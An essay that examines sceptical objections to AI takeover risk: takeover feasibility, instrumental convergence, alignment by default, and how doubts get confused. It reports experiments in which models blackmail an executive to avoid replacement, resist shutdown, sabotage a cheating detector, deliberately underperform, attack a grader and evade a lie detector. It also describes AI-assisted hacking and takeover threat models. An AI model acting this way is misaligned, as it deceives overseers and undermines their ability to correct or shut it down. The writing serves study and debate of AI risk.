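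Another reader thought that only an AI in a narrow range of ability would give a warning shot, one clever enough to want control and plan for it but not clever enough to see that it would lose. But titotal had already suggested why an AI might attack even if it would probably lose. If it has a 10% chance of winning now and expects a stronger rival with different goals to appear next month, waiting could leave it with no chance. A third reader wondered how much such an attack would help us. If the stronger rival is also hostile, people have only a month to act on the warning, and if it is friendly, they may not have needed one.

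The labels in the table also make the range of outcomes look narrower than it is. A failed attack could still kill millions of people, and titotal accepts that a great many people may die before we reach safety. Some warning shots might also be too mild to change anything. For example, people may treat a break-in during a test, such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as one company's security problem.

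### How much intelligence can achieve

In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, listed gaps in the argument for AI catastrophe. In Part C, she asks whether AIs would be superior enough to people to overpower them. Like Chollet, she doubts that people became powerful through individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

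An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore be no match for a society. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI's power would also depend on what people allow it to own and do. If it works for a company, the company's owners receive what it earns. People can also narrow the gap by using AI tools themselves, and they may refuse to give sensitive jobs to systems they don't trust. In some tasks there may be little room to do better than people already do, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can beat a competent player.

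These points are strong objections to the idea that one clever machine working alone could take over. They are weaker against Karnofsky's 300 million copies, which would be enough workers for 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace herself says the outcome depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it goes into seizing power. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity already knows. In several of her scenarios, people keep control at first, but she allows that AIs might still take power in the long run.

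MIRI emphasizes speed more. It suggests imagining a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as we do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that they couldn't develop technology ten thousand times as fast, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let you buy groceries a hundred times faster, because you would still face traffic and spend time in the shop.

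How much this concession matters depends on how far thought can replace testing. Suppose human engineers would need ten years to develop a new kind of robot factory, half of it spent thinking and half spent building and testing. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about four and a half hours, but the project would still take five years. If better planning also eliminated nine-tenths of the building and testing, the project would take six months. MIRI expects such savings and gives the example of space-probe engineers, who plan carefully because they can't run many tests. But those engineers rely on physics that earlier experiments established. Planning would save much less time in a field where nobody knows the rules yet.

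Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence matters less than power, by which they mean the ability to change the world around you. People can use AI to increase their own power, and can withhold power from AI by limiting what each system has access to and requiring it to work reliably in low-stakes jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through dangerous or important work over decades, as electricity did through factories.

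The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 that this argument considered only the most cautious users. That month, xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to using it to check facts. An AI that wanted power could look for the least careful users. But asking a chatbot questions is very different from giving it control of a power station, and the example doesn't show that power companies would be as careless.

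In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Both held that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if anyone built and deployed it soon. So much of the apparent dispute about takeover was about whether such AI is coming soon. A reader who cites *AI as Normal Technology* as proof that even such an AI would be easy to control is claiming more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

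### Evidence on persuasion and hacking

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it harder to recruit the human helpers that Karnofsky imagines in a takeover.

Experiments have shown that AI can be very persuasive. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4 online. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time when it had some personal information about its opponent. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues then tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

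These studies measured opinions on political and social questions. Someone who moves a few points towards supporting a policy has not acted against her own interests, and doesn't have to explain herself to colleagues or the police. The studies therefore don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they don't support it much either, because an AI might need to persuade only a few people out of millions, and could also pay them.

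AI has made clearer progress in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80–90% of the work, though it also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. People chose the targets in that case, but not in the Hugging Face hack.

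The two cases weaken any argument that AI can't get into computers without authorization, but they don't show that it could stay there once people try to remove it. Defenders can disconnect machines, replace them and call the police, and an AI trying to take over would have to survive this, probably many times. A more informative test would put an AI inside a realistic copy of a large company's network, tell the defenders it was there, and give them a month to remove it.

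## Objections about what AI would want

Cara, the invented sceptic who expects powerful AI and thinks it could take over, gives only a 1.6% chance that it would have hostile goals. "Hostile" combines two claims, that the AI would try to take control and that the result would be catastrophic. Cara might reach 1.6% by seeing a 2% chance that the AI would try and an 80% chance that its rule would be catastrophic, or with those two percentages swapped.

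In the first case, Cara is making a prediction that experiments on AI systems can support or undermine. In the second, she expects AI to take control and mostly doesn't mind, which is a judgement about what kind of future is good. One can find out which she means by asking whether she would be sorry if AI took control.

### Tools without goals

Most sceptics of this kind predict that AI won't try to seize power. Their simplest argument is that AI is a tool like a calculator, which doesn't want anything and so has no reason to seize power. LeCun made a version of this point in a 2019 Facebook argument, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task with no regard to the objective.

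Since then, developers have built agents that work towards a goal for hours. In Part A of her list of gaps in the argument, Katja Grace explains that people want systems that can pursue a goal because they save users the work of deciding each step.

But Grace thinks "goal-directed" covers very different things. A utility maximiser, at one extreme, scores every possible outcome and always does whatever it expects to score highest, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. A thermostat is near the other extreme. Systems in between usually bring about a result but don't look for new ways to do so. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy for years without ever trying to take over the street to keep out the dust.

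One reply is that competition will push AI towards the maximising extreme. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems, so they reward it for persisting when the obvious methods fail, and safety rules will sometimes be in the way of a persistent system. Another reply is that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so a clever one will make itself more consistent.

Grace answers that an agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may not succeed. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, its preferences still go in a circle. Customers may not want a maximiser anyway, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

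The claim that AI has no goals is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. A weaker claim, that an AI's goals will be limited and short-lived, is more plausible. Grace points out in Part B of her list that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering money to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a century ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI to do so. But they do want help with projects that last years, and an AI that could take over in a year wouldn't need to plan for a century.

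### Designed systems and evolved drives

Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans evolved through competition, so our reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals. A designed AI need not have those goals. It could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They note that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live largely alone, and that the females don't seek dominance.

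People who fear AI accept much of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. It allows for a brilliant shmoo as well as a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. The thesis contradicts the view that a very intelligent machine must be kind, and also the view that it must be power-hungry. But it concerns only which goals are possible, not which ones an AI will probably have.

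The main reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made this argument to LeCun using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering the coffee, nothing else affects its score, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it can disable the person first. Disabling the person is therefore the best plan, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

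The result depends on the scoring. If the robot loses half a point for disabling someone, doing so is worth only 0.5 and the robot should leave the person alone. LeCun's main answer was that designers would include a safeguard like this, as carmakers include brakes, and would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to. He said they could add new terms to the objective if something unforeseen went wrong, and that the robot would stop trying to survive once it had delivered the coffee. His other replies were about how people could defeat a rogue machine, so they express doubts about takeover.

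Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan in real life, since people would retaliate. He argued that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point that designers give machines the wrong objective all the time, since Facebook had done so with an enormously powerful system. LeCun thought it showed that people notice side effects and correct them. Both descriptions of Facebook are fair, but its software had no means of resisting the correction.

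Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said the dispute was about whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By then the argument was no longer about evolution, and LeCun said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

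Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as turntrout, later complained that nobody in the debate had seen what they should be debating. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for an AI, given what we believe about its objective, or how likely the AI is to learn to seek power.

A more recent version of Pinker's argument, published by Human Progress, compares AI to a domesticated animal that people shape to be cooperative and safe. It also warns against letting AI evolve in uncontrolled competition. This matters because a market can work like natural selection. If companies keep copying the agents that make the most money, they may end up with greedier agents than anyone meant to design.

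### Criticism of instrumental convergence

A simple example supports part of the case for instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI ranks four outcomes, and we have no idea which it prefers. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the AI can choose among the other three. There is a three in four chance that its favourite is behind the second door, so it will probably choose the door that keeps more options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of simple environments. Their theorems describe the best possible behaviour for a given goal, which may differ from what a trained system learns to do.

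In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea. He found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are and give it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and improving itself. He concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

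Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is somewhat more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents with many different goals have reason to pursue power, but we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we already know what it wants. A large laboratory, for example, gives power to an AI that wants to cure diseases but may be useless to one that wants to win elections. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

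Whether an AI would try to take over depends partly on whether it could succeed, because an AI with no chance gains little from trying. Cara's 2% therefore has to apply to AI that might win. This is a difficulty for her because people can test only weaker systems today.

### Intelligence and kindness

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good because it was intelligent. Pinker comes close to this when he discusses stories about AI that follows an order too literally, such as one that turns everyone into paperclips. In Popular Science he says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself. In his view, an AI clever enough to rewire our brains would be unlikely to misunderstand a request for paperclips.

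The claim that an intelligent AI would understand what people meant is a good objection to stories about misunderstanding. But an AI could know exactly what people meant and not care, just as a con man knows what his victim hopes for and cheats him anyway. To rule this out, a sceptic must also assume that reasoning leads to moral truths and that anyone who grasps those truths will act on them.

Human behavior provides some evidence against the second premise. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% outside philosophy. A defender of the premise can reply that hunger affects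 professors but not AI. But then the AI's kindness would depend on its drives as well as its intelligence.

Even if intelligence did bring kindness, a wise and kind superintelligence might still take control because it saw how badly people were running things. Someone who argues that intelligence brings kindness may really be saying that AI rule would be good.

### Values learnt in training

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so the more important question may be which goals training produces. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that most people turn out reasonably decent even though parents and teachers have only crude tools for shaping children. Developers have much better tools, they say, because they can read and change every number inside an AI, reset its memory and repeat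 an experiment as often as they like.

Belrose and Pope also think training would remove any secret plan an AI had to kill people. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers in whatever direction improves its performance. Belrose and Pope argue that circuits used for plotting would be wasted, so training would repurpose them for more useful work.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, disagreed in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so not every learning system removes unused desires. Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model, continually changing itself as it thinks. If so, he says, much of Pope and Belrose's essay wouldn't apply. Belrose has denied that the argument depends on AI resembling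 today's models.

Even an easy method of control helps only if everyone uses it. Byrnes expects somebody to build an AI that badly wants something. They might do it to win a war or get rich, or because they think it unethical to make minds with no aspirations of their own. He seems right about this, though if there were many obedient AIs, that one would have to beat them to take over.

Nate Soares's objection, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, is about situations that never came up in training. He compares Belrose and Pope's optimism to praising squirrels for how well evolution has trained them to reproduce. Nobody expects a squirrel to invent birth control, so we learn little from the fact that none has. Evolution also produced humans, who did invent it once they were clever enough. The baby dragon posed the same problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*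 disputes MIRI's pessimism and takes this problem to be the core of MIRI's case that alignment is hard.

People also dispute how precisely an AI's values must match ours. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies in Part B that people who forget boredom when describing human values are like a child who leaves the nose off a face when drawing from memory. AI that learns from examples draws excellent faces, and it may also learn values well. People's values differ too, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse a ruler than some other human.

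The comparison with faces has a weakness, because a program that draws faces only has to produce typical ones, while an AI that acts on its values looks for the outcome it rates highest. That outcome may exploit a small error in the values it learned. Similarly, a teacher who has learned to recognise good essays from a thousand examples can still give top marks to a clever fake. Grace can answer that nobody has to build an AI that pushes its values to such an extreme, a reply that draws on her doubts about maximisers.

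### Alignment by default

Language models have given this optimism a more specific basis. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that these models absorb values from the human writing they learn to predict. Writing is full of promises, excuses and accusations, and a model can't predict what follows an accusation without learning that it calls for a response. Later training selects from behaviour the model has already learnt. Cosmos Institute accepts that orthogonality is true in the abstract but thinks it is misleading about systems built this way.

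The essay raises an obvious objection to its own argument, that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain isn't therefore a saint. It replies that later training can draw on the whole range of human conduct the model has learnt. That explains how developers get the model to act like a saint, but it doesn't show that the model will keep doing so when circumstances change.

A sceptic also can't rely fully on both this argument and Pinker's. Pinker says we can relax because AI didn't evolve and so needn't share our urge to dominate, whereas Cosmos Institute is reassured that AI learns to be like us, and adds that models "inherit all of us". The people who wrote the text that models learn from did evolve, and some of them wrote admiringly about conquerors.

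In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a safety researcher who posts as agarriga makes the more practical argument that today's models are mostly nice and developers can use each one to help train the next, which will be only slightly more capable. In a 2025 paper, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave report training a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. "Surely it can't be this easy?!" agarriga writes. It may not be, because in some settings Cundy and Gleave's models learnt to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time.

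The biggest objection agarriga sees is that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. agarriga answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in the reasoning they write out before acting, and that nobody has seen them plotting a takeover there. This is a fair point about current models, though their written reasoning leaves things out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. A model with no chance of taking over also has little reason to think about it, so the absence of such thoughts in current models is weaker evidence about stronger ones.

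### Experiments on what models want

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested what 16 models from several companies do when a goal conflicts with people's wishes. Each model handled email for an invented firm and learnt that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and knew of no such case in real use.

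Claude Opus 4's behavior in a separate run counts against the objection that the models guessed they were being tested and played along. It blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that the situation was a test. However, a model's statement about what it believes may be part of the story.

Alternatively, models may do what they think their users want. In an earlier experiment by the research group Apollo, a model trading shares under pressure to make money used inside information. agarriga compares the model to the knights who killed Thomas Becket after hearing Henry II complain about him. Strong instructions for or against the behaviour moved its rate close to 100% or 0% respectively.

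The same dispute arose over shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models working through a series of simple problems interfered with a mechanism that was about to turn them off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Several models still interfered when Palisade ran further tests with clearer instructions, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The conflicting orders explain part of the behaviour, but apparently not all of it.

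Other experiments change a model's training to see how its behaviour changes elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). On a selection of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a class on security. So the model seems to have learnt something about the kind of character who would secretly write insecure code.

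OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives evidence for that explanation. It found patterns inside such models related to misaligned characters, and showed that these patterns helped to cause the bad behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models also describe themselves differently, and that their self-descriptions change again when researchers retrain them to behave well.

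The result is evidence against the view that developers get only the values they train for. It also somewhat supports Cosmos Institute, because the models began acting like a recognisable human villain and researchers could reverse the change.

A similar change can happen in training closer to what companies do. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating generalised to worse behaviour, and when they asked the model to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved far less in other ways.

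Training can also reduce this kind of behaviour. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of doing so fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for some of the improvement.

### How to read the experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, collected striking anecdotes and saw sentences where a chimpanzee was often copying its trainer. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of AI scheming also rely too much on anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe behaviour in terms of what a model "wants" without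 a theory of what that means. They still think the risk deserves study.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies more to some of these experiments than to others. If a model blackmails someone after researchers have removed most of the alternatives, we learn little about how often it would do so elsewhere. Betley's comparison with the security class and DeepMind's comparison with the clearer instructions are the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Both made the results less alarming but more informative about the cause.

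Developers now publish their own risk assessments. In October 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. In April 2026 it said a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was its best aligned so far but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk. It explained this by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

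Cosmos Institute discusses the troubling behaviour that Anthropic reported in Mythos. The model attacked another model that was grading its work, and apparently did worse than it could on one evaluation to look less suspicious. Cosmos Institute interprets this as the behaviour of a desperate professional cutting corners, rather than an alien pursuing a secret goal. It cites an Anthropic study of another model, which resorted to blackmail more often when researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with desperation.

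That explanation may well be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Avoiding scrutiny by hiding one's abilities is useful for a great many goals, so it is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, whether the model learned it from human examples or worked it out itself.

Cara can say that no experiment has found a current model with a lasting wish to rule the world. The misbehaviour that researchers have found mostly serves the task at hand or depends on how they trained and instructed the model. But if her 2% estimate depends on her confidence that training gives an AI the values its makers intended, Betley's and MacDiarmid's results should raise it. It should fall if models kept behaving well in tests they couldn't recognise as tests, even when misbehaving would have been to their advantage.

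### Whether AI control would be bad

None of this evidence bears directly on the version of Cara who expects AI to take control and mostly doesn't mind. Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky about explosive self-improvement, has given the best-known defence of an attitude like hers, summed up in the title of his essay *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*.

Hanson starts from the fact that values change. Someone from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking, and our own descendants will probably shock us, with or without AI. We can't control distant generations, and most of us don't think we are entitled to. Advanced AI would also descend from us, since people will make it and it will learn from our culture. Hanson calls such AIs "mind children", a phrase he borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He thinks that if we would accept strange human descendants, we need a reason to reject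 strange artificial ones, and he suspects the reason is often just partiality towards our own kind.

Hanson also expects AI to develop gradually, among many competing systems, and to remain subject to law and property for much the same reasons that people do. Someone could accept his view of the future's values but reject these predictions, or the other way round.

One reply is that people alive today have interests of their own. Medieval people died of old age and disease, and their descendants didn't kill them. A parent can accept that her children will live differently after she is gone and still object to their killing her. Hanson's argument works best for a slow, peaceful takeover, in which people retire comfortably and AI gradually comes to run things, and it doesn't justify a violent one.

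A deeper reply is that human values have changed only within limits. Someone from the year 1000 would be shocked by modern life but would recognise friendship, grief, jokes and pride in good work. An AI's values could be outside those limits. Bostrom imagines a technologically astonishing economy with nobody conscious in it, which he calls a Disneyland without children. Most people who are relaxed about mind children would presumably see that world as a loss, and Yudkowsky's single repeated moment too, even if somebody is there to enjoy it.

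Hanson could say that such empty futures are unlikely, because AI that learns from us and has to operate in a complicated society will keep much of what we care about. But evidence can count against this prediction about what AI would be like. Grace's point about the range of human values is also relevant. If an AI's values fell within that range, its rule might be no worse than rule by strangers.

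A friend could test what Cara's judgement depends on by describing two futures in which AI has taken control and nobody has died violently. In one, the AIs have friends, make art and argue about philosophy. In the other, they feel nothing and spend the next billion years making paperclips. If Cara approves of the first and is horrified by the second, she cares what the AIs are like, and her calm depends on expecting AIs she would approve of. If neither future bothers her, she disagrees with most believers about what is worth having, and forecasts about AI won't settle that disagreement.

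## How one doubt passes for another

Cara could say "AI doesn't worry me" whichever version of the objection about values she held. People also confuse doubts that differ more than these versions do, often because they answer a question about one kind of AI while picturing another.

### Picturing a weaker system

Someone who says AI wouldn't want to take over may be thinking of the chatbot that drafts her emails, and she is probably right about that chatbot. But the argument for catastrophe is about AI that could run a company or plan a war. If she has never pictured such a system, her objection about AI values may rest on an unspoken doubt that anyone will build one.

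Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gave an answer of this kind when the podcaster Liron Shapira asked him, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, whether a data centre full of AI geniuses could defeat humanity. Vardi said that AI so far has no desires of its own. An agent told to book flights looks for good flights, and doesn't decide to get rich with the customer's money. That is a fair description of a booking agent, but a booking agent isn't capable of defeating humanity, and Shapira asked about systems that might be. Vardi himself expects much more capable systems, since he wouldn't bet against AI surpassing the human brain at all economically useful work by 2050.

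A simple test is to repeat the claim about a stronger system. Someone who says that AI wants nothing can be asked whether that would also be true of an AI that has run a chip manufacturer for five years, outmanoeuvred its competitors and persuaded regulators to side with it. If she answers that nobody will ever build such a system, her doubt is about whether powerful AI will be built. If she still thinks it would be harmless, because its makers will have trained it to serve people, her real objection is about AI values, and experiments on how training shapes an AI's goals should matter to her.

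Believers can make the opposite mistake. They may read that a chatbot threatened someone in an experiment and imagine a superintelligence making the same threat, though the chatbot's threat had no effect.

### Expecting AI to lose because it won't get far

"It could never beat us" can also hide a doubt that powerful AI will be built. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI policy in the Trump White House, has explained why he isn't a "doomer". The reply *what if superintelligence is just weak* interprets him as believing superintelligence won't be very powerful, and objects that an AI wouldn't have to be all-knowing or all-powerful to wipe us out, only better than us.

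Whatever Ball meant, "superintelligence won't be very powerful" can express two different beliefs. One person might doubt that powerful AI can be built, because they think no machine will ever be far better than people at research, planning and persuasion. Another might accept that a machine could be far better at all of these but doubt that it could take over, because it would lack factories and soldiers.

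Suppose Marta is asked how likely AI would be to take over if it were hostile. She thinks AI as good as human experts would have a 1% chance, and superintelligence an 80% chance. She also gives an 85% chance that AI will reach expert level and go no further, a 5% chance that it will reach superintelligence, and a 10% chance that it will never reach expert level, in which case she sees no danger. Her overall answer is the sum of the chances for each level:

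(85% × 1%) + (5% × 80%) = 0.85% + 4% ≈ 5%

Now suppose a year of fast progress changes what she expects. She gives expert level 30% as the highest level AI will reach, and superintelligence 60%:

(30% × 1%) + (60% × 80%) = 0.3% + 48% ≈ 48%

Her estimate has risen tenfold, although she hasn't changed her mind about who would win at either level. When she used to say a hostile AI would almost certainly lose, she was mostly expressing doubt that anyone would build superintelligence.

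She does have some doubt about takeover itself, because she thinks expert-level AI would almost always lose. If Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies persuaded her to give expert-level AI an 80% chance of winning as well, her 5% would become 72%, even if she still expected people to build the same things. So a friend who wants to understand her 5% should ask for her answer at each level separately.

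### Trusting good AIs to stop bad ones

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to police whose jurisdiction covers only AI.

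The argument that AI police would defeat a hostile AI sounds like a doubt about takeover, but it also depends on the police having the right values. Bengio suggested that the defensive robots, which would be armed, might have the wrong values too. LeCun replied that if people can build AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its objectives, they can build equally clever AI to set those objectives. Bengio answered that when researchers train one program to judge another, the judge tends to be biased.

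Another difficulty is that we would need the defenders only if some AI had already turned hostile, and that would itself be a reason to trust them less. Suppose Tomas is 90% sure that developers' training methods are sound. If they are, he thinks the defenders will be loyal, but there is still a 10% chance that some powerful AI will turn hostile, perhaps because a criminal retrains it. If the methods are unsound, some AI is certain to turn hostile, and the defenders can't be trusted either.

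When a hostile AI appears, Tomas's confidence that the defenders are loyal should fall from 90% to about 47%. Beforehand, there was a 9% chance (90% × 10%) that the methods were sound and a hostile AI would appear anyway, and a 10% chance (10% × 100%) that the methods were unsound and one would appear. The chance that the methods were sound is now 9 ÷ (9 + 10), or about 47%.

The fall would be smaller if different companies had trained the defenders by different methods. A sceptic who relies on defensive AI should therefore worry if developers all use the same method.

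### Calling the risk a distraction

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues found versions of this objection in a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. They reconstruct it in two premises:

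1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.

Neither premise contradicts any step of the argument for catastrophe. A person could accept both and still expect AI to kill everyone, just as a doctor could agree that worrying about a patient's cancer had distracted everyone from his broken leg and still expect the cancer to kill him.

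Swoboda and colleagues aren't convinced by the objection even as a claim about distraction. They found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time, which is a large part of the critics' complaint.

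People often combine the complaint that AI catastrophe is a distraction with other objections. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was very unlikely and speculative. She said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values, and added that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from more important things. Her remark about values, unlike the complaint about distraction, denies a step in the argument for catastrophe. If she is right about values, the complaint is much stronger, because people would be neglecting real harms for an imaginary one.

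One could ask a critic whether she would still call extinction a distraction if she thought it had a 20% chance of happening by 2040. If she would not, her real objection is that the chance is low, and she can then say which step makes it low. Likewise, a believer who dismisses biased hiring software as a distraction from extinction hasn't shown that the software is fair.

### Motive depends on means

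A person may also count one doubt twice. Zador argues that killing people would be a poor plan for a robot because they would retaliate. This sounds like a point about what the robot would want, but it depends on the robot being too weak to survive the retaliation. A sceptic who says "it wouldn't try, and anyway it couldn't win" has only one reason if she thinks it wouldn't try because it couldn't win.

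Suppose an AI can get 20% of what it wants by cooperating with people, all of it by taking over, and none of it if a takeover attempt fails. It should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 20%. On Marta's estimates, an AI with the same goals at both levels would behave well at expert level, where its chance of success is 1%, and attack as a superintelligence, where its chance is 80%.

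Ben's 70% chance of hostile goals is hard to reconcile with his 1.6% chance of success, because a competent AI that knew those odds would usually wait. So Ben must expect AI to be reckless or badly informed, or to get so little from cooperating that even a 1.6% chance is worth taking. If it does wait, it will behave just as well as an AI in the world Cara expects, and nobody will be able to tell from its good behaviour whether Ben or Cara is right.

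An AI that could take over might still have no motive to do so. The calculation above applies to an AI that compares all its options and picks the best, and in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* Grace doubts that AI has to be like that. Her doubt doesn't depend on how powerful AI is, so a sceptic can hold it alongside a doubt about takeover without counting the same reason twice.

### Asking one question at a time

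One can separate the doubts by granting a premise and asking about the next:

1. Will AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer exist by 2050?
2. Suppose it does. Will AI far better than the best people at research, planning and persuasion exist by then too?
3. Suppose that also exists, with millions of copies running, and many of them try to take control. Do they succeed?
4. Suppose they could succeed, but you don't know what they want. Do they try?
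5. Suppose they try and succeed. How bad is that?
6. Suppose you thought all of this had a one in ten chance of happening. Would you still rather people worked on something else?

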